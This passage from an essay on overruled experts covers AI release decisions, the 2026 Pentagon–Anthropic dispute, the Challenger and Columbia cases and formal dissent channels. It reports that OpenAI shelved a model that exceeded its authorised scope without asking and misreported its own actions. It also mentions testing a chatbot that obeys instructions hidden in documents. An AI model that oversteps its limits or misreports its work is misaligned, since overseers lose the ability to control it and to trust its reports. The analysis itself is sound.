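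The main argument for deference mostly doesn't apply in an AI company, because nobody elected the chief executive and most of the people whom a bad release would hurt have no vote on whether the chief executive stays. Huntington's argument that each level must be able to rely on the one below still partly applies, since a company can't release anything if every engineer reopens every decision. But a company that releases a model late does much less damage than an army that ignores its government. Staff at an AI company mostly have the same duties as any other employee, which are to work honestly, keep legitimate secrets and not sabotage the employer. Those duties rule out deliberately stalling the work. They don't oblige a researcher to help with a release that she thinks will hurt people, although the company may replace her if she refuses.

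Defenders of the executives have three good replies. The first is that staff are unelected too. A safety researcher with the power to stop a release would be deciding what risks strangers run, with no better mandate than the executive has. This is correct. The executive's lack of a mandate gives the researcher a reason to withhold her own work, but no right to make the decision in the executive's place. She can easily do the first without the second unless the company's rules require her signature before a release, in which case declining to sign is a veto. A company can avoid that by letting an executive sign in the executive's own name despite her objection.

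The executives also answer to directors who can dismiss them, regulators who can fine the company and injured people who can sue. Where lawmakers have set a safety standard and the model meets it, the executive can fairly say that elected officials have accepted the remaining risk, and a researcher who still objects is in much the same position as an agency tester. Their accountability is weaker where no such standard exists, because directors owe their duties chiefly to the company and its investors, and lawsuits usually come after the harm.

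The third reply is that experts disagree, as Feaver and Kohn say of generals. Suppose a company has 20 testers who each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model unsafe, and who make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one objects to a safe model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so if every tester had a veto, the company would block most of its safe models. In practice testers share data and make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but the most worried tester would still decide whether to release. This is a strong argument against individual vetoes. It is much weaker against letting a tester object, decline to take part or leave, because the release can still go ahead.

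### Estimating a risk and choosing to accept it

A decision to deploy depends on how likely the system is to cause harm, how large the harm would be and how much the deployment is worth. In the simplest version, a leader should go ahead when

*probability of harm × size of harm < value of the benefit.*

Suppose testers at an agency find a 2 percent chance that a system will cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever units the agency uses. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. A leader who values the benefit at 15 should stop, and one who values it at 30 may go ahead, even if both accept all the testers' figures. The two leaders disagree about how much the benefit matters. Tests can't settle that, and voters chose the leader to judge it. Testers who are overruled on this basis have lost an argument about values, and they have no special claim to decide such questions.

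The leader who values the benefit at 15 still wants to go ahead, but at that value the deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1.5 percent. If the leader announces that it is "more like 1 percent," the expected loss falls to 10 and the deployment seems justified, but the leader has overruled the testers' estimate. The leader may have good grounds for this, such as a lower figure from another team or a record of these testers overestimating risks. Without some reason of that kind, the leader has only replaced the evidence with a more convenient number.

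Under Feaver's account, an elected leader may still go ahead, because the right to be wrong includes being wrong about facts. But the testers are in a much stronger position to press the point, and in a company, where the executive has no such right, they have good reason to ask for an answer before helping. In either setting, the leader may act against the estimate but may not fairly ask the testers to change it. If they found 2 percent, the file should record 2 percent, with the leader's reasons for preferring 1 percent under the leader's name. Overruled testers can clarify their position by asking which of the three quantities the leader disputes.

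Keeping the estimate on file matters because the outcome will seldom show who was right. Even if the 2 percent figure is correct, nothing goes wrong in 49 deployments out of 50, and the testers look like alarmists each time.

The split also shows why an executive's judgement of the benefit deserves less deference than an elected leader's. Suppose a company worth 100 faces the same 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. It can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2, while the expected loss to everyone is 20. If the release would earn the company 15, the executives gain by going ahead and the public loses. But if customers would also gain 10 that the company can't charge for, the total benefit is 25 and the release is worthwhile. So a researcher can't assume that a profitable release is harmful, but she can ask whether the executives have counted losses that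 would fall on other people. Politicians have a milder form of the same problem, since the worst that most of them face is losing office, and the people harmed may live abroad or be too young to vote.

Facts and values are harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. Estimating the size of the harm requires value judgements, because someone has to decide how a death compares with a sum of money or a wrongful arrest. The benefit also depends on facts that testers may know better than anyone. A leader may value an accurate document summariser at 30, but if testers find that it misses half of the important documents, it may be worth only 15.

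Testers may also honestly report a range, such as 0.5 to 5 percent, instead of a single probability. For the leader who values the benefit at 30, the break-even point is 3 percent, which lies inside that range, so the decision depends on whether supporters have to prove that the system is safe or objectors have to prove that it isn't. That is a policy question, as is whether to treat a small chance of an irreversible disaster as worse than its expected loss. A tester who calls a system "unsafe" has also made a choice about how much risk is too much. If the tester instead says, "We found a 2 percent chance of this failure, and we would not accept more than 1 percent," the leader can accept the finding and reject the threshold.

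### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The distinctions between employees and sellers and between estimates and values both bear on the 2026 fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Most of the facts below come from Judge Lin's list of what neither side disputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Under those terms, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

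That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put the lawful-use clause in all its contracts for AI services.

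Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to the military and the other treats it as essential.

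Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that depended on it up to six months. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Agencies with no role in defence, such as the housing finance regulator, also stopped using Claude.

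Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater." The agreement divided people at OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over it, and employees of OpenAI and Google had already signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, says the government accepted OpenAI's conditions for ending a contract after calling the same conditions intolerable when they came from Anthropic. He also lists OpenAI among the companies that supported Anthropic's challenge to the designation. If he is right about the conditions, the Pentagon's objection was at least partly to Anthropic itself.

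Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memo, on March 2, after the announcement. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought its limits had been crossed, that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely abandoned the first claim. Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, can't see what users type into it, and can replace it only with a new model that the Pentagon tests first.

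The second claim has more support. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission, in real time, if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

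### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on March 26. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

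In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, given it no fair chance to respond, and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The appeals court's majority took a different view on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and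 upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Because the cases involve different statutes, the courts could both be right about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The courts disagree more directly about motive. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence was that the limits had been in force for two years without complaint, that nobody in the government raised a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press, and that both Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures. Katsas's majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. The timing can't fully settle which explanation is right, because the press coverage and the deadlock came in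 the same weeks. The breadth of the measures favours Lin's reading, since a dispute over military contract terms gave the Pentagon no reason to forbid its contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

Henderson's phrase touches on the difference between open refusal and slow-rolling. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would secretly change its models to reflect its own moral views, which would be a supplier's version of slow-rolling. But Anthropic had named its two limits in the contract, explained them to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier. If the government punishes open refusal as sabotage, suppliers with similar doubts have less reason to disclose them. Lin also cited a brief from 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the measures would chill "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology.

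The California ruling was still in effect when the Washington court decided its case, so one designation is void and the other stands. The one that stands bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in military systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse expects a rehearing because, in three major cases since 2018, that court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. The designations did not end the government's work with Anthropic. In April the company discussed its new Mythos model with White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it.

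### Whether a company's refusal is undemocratic

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Wiblin considers the best version of this charge to be that of Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril. Luckey argues that even a harmless-looking term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that a supplier with a say in those decisions is making policy that belongs to elected leaders.

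Luckey's worry applies to the reported offer to grant exceptions by phone. An officer who has to ask a company's permission during an operation depends on someone with no public authority, and an hour's delay by the company may decide the outcome. The objection is much weaker against a limit that both sides can apply without consulting the supplier, although any limit needs some interpretation.

Wiblin answers that Luckey confuses two ideas. Democracy lets the public choose the leaders who decide on national security, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply goods or labour for every purpose the government names, on the government's terms, under threat of ruin. Wiblin, Lin and Amodei all accept that a government might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer scruples and end its contract with Anthropic, so the disagreement is mainly about what the Pentagon did beyond changing supplier. Luckey's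 argument justifies ending the contract, but it gives little support to punishing the company's unrelated business.

Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to set limits on the military as wanted to leave the military free to use AI as it chooses. The poll weakens the claim that Anthropic defied the public, but it doesn't give the company a mandate. Voters also elected the president, and poll respondents don't have to weigh the needs of a particular operation. If the public wants these limits, Congress can write them into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

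The argument that a seller may decline terms is strongest when the buyer has alternatives. Hegseth said he had many, so Anthropic's refusal is hard to describe as a veto. If Claude had been the only system able to do an essential job, the refusal would have been much closer to a veto. Even then, the government could have used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed and courts can interpret, so the right to refuse isn't absolute. To do so, the government would have had to argue that it needed Claude, rather than that Claude was dangerous.

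Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that the right to refuse matters less than power. Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson reasons that no government will let a private company build something so powerful and set conditions on its use. Wiblin thinks this may be a sound prediction but doesn't show that the government was right. He adds that a government worried about that power would have made rules for the whole industry, whereas this one singled out one company and offered its rivals looser terms.

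Separating estimates from values narrows what Anthropic can claim. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that both limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. That explanation fits the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance, although Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values," which is a reason to decline a sale but not evidence about how Claude performs.

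Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks." On questions of values, this is the ordinary rule of civilian control, but it doesn't establish how large the risks are. At the February meeting, Hegseth did not dispute Anthropic's view that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Accepting the clause would have let the Pentagon, which tests each model before using it, decide whether to use Claude in them. Its testers would then have had to judge whether Claude was reliable enough, and they will have to do the same for whichever system replaces it.

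## Advising and objecting inside the organisation

Much of the argument about overruled experts assumes that they gave clear advice and that the decision-maker heard it, but at least one of these is doubtful in two of the most cited American cases.

### Advice that failed

Golby asks whether General Harold Johnson, the Army chief of staff who considered resigning over Vietnam, had first told his superiors what he thought. Discussions of the general usually focus on whether he should have quit. In 1965 he wanted to call up the reserves for the war, but President Lyndon Johnson decided against it. The historian Lewis Sorley holds that the general was sharply critical during the deliberations. Golby points to other evidence that he never fully explained his reservations to the defense secretary or the president, before or after the decision.

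Congress didn't get a full account either, according to H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), a history of how the United States entered the ground war. McMaster, then an Army officer, wrote that General Johnson deliberately misled members of Congress because Johnson believed he owed "allegiance principally to the President." If so, Johnson failed to give Congress an honest professional opinion, a duty that even the strictest defenders of deference accept.

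McMaster argued that the Joint Chiefs, split by rivalry between the services, let the president and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara escalate in small steps without telling them plainly that the strategy would fail. Some critics who urged General Dempsey to resign in 2014 read McMaster's book as condemning the chiefs for "quietly carrying out orders they knew to be wrong." Golby calls that a misreading. On a narrower reading, the chiefs were wrong to keep quiet while the decision was still open, and resigning later would have been a poor substitute for the advice they withheld. General Johnson's conduct fits the narrower reading better. Candour might not have changed the decision, though, because the president also had domestic reasons to avoid a call-up.

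On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and their colleagues thought the rubber would be too stiff in the cold to seal quickly. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. The forecast was below freezing.

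NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then left the conference call to talk among themselves. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching, and the engineers who had objected did not get a vote. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven crew members died.

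The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the NASA officials who gave final approval didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. Those officials never overruled the engineers, because managers at Thiokol and at NASA's booster centre had stopped the objection from reaching them. McDonald's refusal to sign had no effect because somebody else could sign.

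The engineers' advice also had a weakness. Asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base." Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals and left out the flights without damage, which made the effect of temperature hard to see. The commission later put the two groups together. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had heat damage to the O-rings, and so did all four flights at 63°F or colder. If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four cold ones is

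C(20,3) ÷ C(24,7) = 1,140 ÷ 346,104, or about 1 in 300.

That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the temperature separating warm from cold flights after seeing the data. It is still a much stronger argument than "away from goodness," and the engineers' company had the data to make it that night.

Better charts might not have been enough. Boisjoly testified that the managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews Thiokol had to show that a launch was safe. With so little data on cold launches, the engineers couldn't prove either, so the outcome depended on which one had to be proved.

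### Golby's rules for giving advice

Golby's proposals for better advice draw on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Officers know what military force can do, what it will cost and how it might go wrong, while politicians decide what the force is for and how much risk to accept. This resembles the division between estimating a risk and deciding whether to take it, although Golby adds that the two kinds of expertise overlap on questions such as alliances and the danger of escalation.

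Golby makes seven recommendations to senior officers. The table applies them to the imaginary tester who found that a government chatbot obeys instructions hidden in documents.

| Golby's recommendation | What the tester would do |
|---|---|
| Give clear advice within your expertise and avoid questions outside it | Report how often hidden instructions fool the chatbot, and leave aside whether the agency should use AI at all |
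| Give appropriate expert advice in public as well as in private | Repeat the finding at an official hearing, but write no opinion articles against the project |
| Give the legislature the same information as the executive | Send a congressional committee that asks the same figures the agency head received |
| State the uncertainty | "It failed in 20 of 400 trials, so the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 percent" |
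| Report the range of opinion in the profession | Mention the colleague who thinks outsiders would struggle to carry out the attack |
| Offer several options and work with the leader to narrow them | Compare a two-month delay, a launch limited to internal documents, and a launch with a person checking each summary |
| Support your estimates and withhold nothing relevant | Hand over all the test records, including those where the chatbot behaved well |

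The recommendation to avoid questions outside one's expertise is strict. Golby thinks officers should not say, even privately, whether a policy is in the national interest. A tester who followed the same rule could describe the failure rate and what it might lead to, but should be careful about calling the launch "unacceptable." If the leader asks for a recommendation, the tester can give one and state the risk threshold behind it.

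Golby also objects to the phrase "best military advice" because it gives an uncertain judgment an authority it can't have, and he prefers "considered military assessment." He warns that officers who inflate troop estimates to get their way damage civilians' confidence in military expertise and so lose some of their autonomy. A tester who exaggerates a danger to win an argument runs the same risk, and the tester's next warning will carry less weight even if it is accurate.

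General Eric Shinseki acted much as Golby recommends. Before the invasion of Iraq, senators asked Shinseki, then the Army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation would need, and he said several hundred thousand. He gave an estimate within his expertise to people entitled to ask for it, and he didn't say whether to invade. The Pentagon's civilian leaders publicly dismissed the figure and went ahead with a smaller force. Golby treats the episode as a rare public example of senior officers giving different advice. It also shows the limit of his proposals, since a leader can ignore good advice. Golby offers no evidence that officers who follow his rules change more decisions than those who don't.

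The board of directors is the nearest equivalent company staff have to a second elected body they could inform. Most testers have no direct route to the board, so their advice reaches the directors only if the company's release procedure carries it there.

### How a laboratory decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the most explicit procedure of this kind. It covers severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it would create a new kind of threat.

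1. Staff run automated tests and compare the scores with warning levels that the company fixed in advance. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. Staff put the results in a written Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders inside the company.
3. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It considers how good the tests were as well as the scores, and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory work by outside experts.
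4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes how the harm could happen, what protections are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protections insufficient and proposes changes.
6. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

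The advisory group can reject the testers' reading of their own results, leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and the board can overrule leadership. Leadership can also decide without involving the group. The testers who do the work in the first two steps cannot stop a release.

Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary, within limits for highly sensitive information, so a tester can find out whether the group accepted the finding. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its reasoning, which it may redact, but it doesn't specifically promise to publish the group's recommendation. An outsider could therefore read why OpenAI released a model without learning that the group had opposed the release.

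OpenAI's leadership may also relax the required protections if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. The company has to confirm that this has happened, admit the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. A tester's objection could therefore fail because of another company's conduct, even if nobody disputes the tester's estimate.

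OpenAI has since added to this procedure. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers obligations under laws such as the EU's AI Act and overlaps with the older *Preparedness Framework*. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached Critical capability. It had not yet done so when its Astra model looked likely to reach that level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

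The Financial Times and OpenAI also disagree about the staff behind the procedure. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the written steps could stay the same while fewer specialists remain to carry them out.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether the safeguards were good enough to deploy a model, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors. Because the chief executive needed the officer's agreement, the officer had more power than an advisory group would. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February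 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so objectors there can no longer rely on that promise.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal governance body has to find the case adequate before general release, so on paper its role is more than advisory. The framework doesn't settle what happens if senior Google executives disagree with the body.

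AI companies' published safety frameworks often don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and three other companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether managers had followed the procedure. The study measured written commitments, and a company may have clearer rules that it doesn't publish. But an employee deciding whether to object would benefit from knowing the rules beforehand.

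### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

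According to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain identified two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One concerned staying within the scope of what the user had authorised, and the other reporting what the model had done during a task. Ray adds that the model went beyond its instructions without asking for further directions. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. These weaknesses matter more in a model that works alone, because a user who isn't watching relies on the model's own account of what it did.

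The published accounts don't identify who made the decision. Jain explained it, but the Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, leadership may have acted before the group met, or the board may have stepped in. The accounts also don't report the model's scores or the score it needed. They don't say whether anyone argued for releasing it, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety staff won an argument or everyone agreed. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, but that doesn't establish whether staff kept using the model internally, which would also be a deployment.

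OpenAI may not have followed the six steps of its framework at all. The framework's three tracked areas do not include deception or overstepping instructions, although evidence that a model is honest can count as a safeguard when its capabilities are dangerous. In its August statement, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet may belong to that newer approach.

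The case shows that internal tests can stop a release late in the process, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. But OpenAI lost fairly little by cancelling this one. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before, so customers already had a recent product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It would have lost much more by cancelling the first model of a new generation while a rival was about to launch. The cases that become public are also a biased sample, since outsiders heard about this cancellation but would rarely hear about a model that the company released over its testers' objections.

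### Formal dissent channels

A company's release procedure passes the testers' findings to its leaders, but it may not pass on the view of one tester who disagrees with the team. Several US agencies have formal dissent channels for such views. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that also try to resolve it. Agencies generally use the second kind for technical disputes, which evidence can often settle.

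| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission: differing professional opinion | State Department: Dissent Channel | NASA: formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees and contractors | US citizen employees | People working on a programme or project |
| What they may contest | A position the agency has already adopted | Foreign policy | A decision on the programme or project |
| Who must answer | The head of the office concerned, after a panel reports | The Secretary of State's policy planning staff | Managers at successively higher levels, up to the agency's head |
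| Whether work stops | Not automatically | No | Preferably, but managers may proceed at their own risk |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has the procedure closest to what an AI tester would need. An employee first tries to settle the matter with a supervisor and then files a written opinion. Three panelists review it. They should have technical knowledge of the issue and, ideally, come from outside the filer's chain of command, and the filer can suggest one of them. The panel interviews the filer and writes a report, and the head of the office then decides. A filer who disagrees can appeal to more senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse also describes surrogates, colleagues who present the case so that the filer can stay anonymous.

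The agency has a separate procedure, called non-concurrence, for disagreements over a draft document. An employee who won't endorse the draft attaches the reasons, and managers have to respond before they issue it. This is closer to the situation of a tester whose employer hasn't yet released the model, since a differing professional opinion comes after the agency has committed itself.

Michael Peck's case illustrates the later procedure. Peck had been the commission's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In 2013 he filed an opinion arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on a fault discovered nearby. The plant kept running while the panel considered his opinion. Peck obtained an independent review and a written answer, but in 2014 the commission rejected both his opinion and his appeal.

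Only a handful of employees file such opinions in a typical year. One reason may be that staff settle most disagreements earlier, which would be a good sign. Another is fear of retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that this fear has often deterred people from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally occurred although most agencies formally forbid it. An outsider can therefore learn little from the low number of filings about how many staff disagree.

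The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats were unhappy about the Vietnam War. An employee writes a message, alone or with others, and the policy planning staff passes it to the Secretary and other senior officials. Under the department's rules, the planning staff should acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department does not have to suspend the policy, convene a panel or reach agreement.

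Employees used the channel 123 times in its first four decades, but their messages have seldom changed a policy by themselves. In 2016, 51 officials used it to call for strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama didn't order them. In 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's restrictions on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that they should "either get with the program or they can go." He was threatening people who had used the official procedure, although the department's rules forbid reprisals.

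Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, was one of the earliest users of the State Department's Dissent Channel. In April 1971 he sent a message from 20 American officials protesting their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger kept their policy and had Blood recalled.

A message from Kabul in July 2021 is harder to judge. Twenty-three embassy employees warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the State Department to speed up the evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message, and the department said it had already been planning along some of the same lines. The warning was largely correct, but Kabul fell about a month later, in mid-August. A reply that took the full 60 working days would have come too late. Blinken later resisted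 giving the message to Congress, arguing that employees would stop writing candidly if their messages became public. The confidentiality that encourages employees to file also keeps outsiders from checking whether leaders took the messages seriously.

NASA rebuilt its procedure after losing a second shuttle. During Columbia's flight in January 2003, engineers worried that a piece of foam had damaged the wing at launch and asked for images. Managers dropped the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. The investigation board found that the engineers had been in the unusual position of having to prove that the situation was unsafe. The Challenger engineers had described being in the same position 17 years earlier.

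NASA then gave engineering, safety and medical officials, whom it calls technical authorities, a reporting line and budget independent of the projects they check. An engineer who disagrees with a decision may record the disagreement and support the decision, or file a formal dissent. For a dissent, the engineer and the manager write down together the facts they agree on, their two positions and the reasons for each. They present this to the next level of managers and technical authorities, and either side can take it further, up to NASA's administrator. The joint statement keeps the manager from leaving out or playing down the engineer's argument, which is roughly what happened on the night before the Challenger launch. The project manager may go ahead while the dispute continues, but has to inform the next level.

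In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, voted against the next shuttle launch because foam could again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor wrote their objections on the document certifying the shuttle as ready, but didn't fight the decision because a crew with a damaged shuttle could have sheltered on the International Space Station. Griffin accepted that NASA might lose the vehicle, but judged that a delay would be worse for the programme. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't show who had estimated the risk better.

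In this case the objectors reached the person entitled to decide, everyone knew what the disagreement was about, and the record showed who had accepted the risk. But Scolese and O'Connor headed NASA's engineering and safety organisations, and the administrator could hardly avoid hearing them. Their experience may not show how well such a channel works for less senior staff. There are few public figures on how often junior engineers file formal dissents or how often they win.

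### A dissent procedure for an AGI project

In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed applying these procedures to AI. The proposal is for a scenario in which the US government has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, into a single project. Employees and contractors could use the project's dissent channel, which, like the nuclear commission's, would have to try to resolve each disagreement. Internal auditors might sit on the review panels, a surrogate could represent an anonymous filer, and filers could appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends stronger legal protection, since it is unsettled whether existing whistleblower law covers people who use dissent channels.

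A panel can take months, so the proposal would also let any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk halt a model's training by telling one designated contact. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and avoid interacting with the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might then have to justify it in writing to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

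Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker who suspects a fault can pull a cord that stops the production line. Mistaken or malicious staff could, however, halt the project repeatedly. If each of a project's 200 technical staff calls one mistaken halt every two years, there will be 100 halts a year. If the contact clears each one in an hour, the project loses 100 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 1 percent. If each takes a day, it loses 100 days out of 365, or 27 percent. The power is therefore practical only if senior staff review halts quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that sabotage is a risk, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause, though that would be slower when a danger was real.

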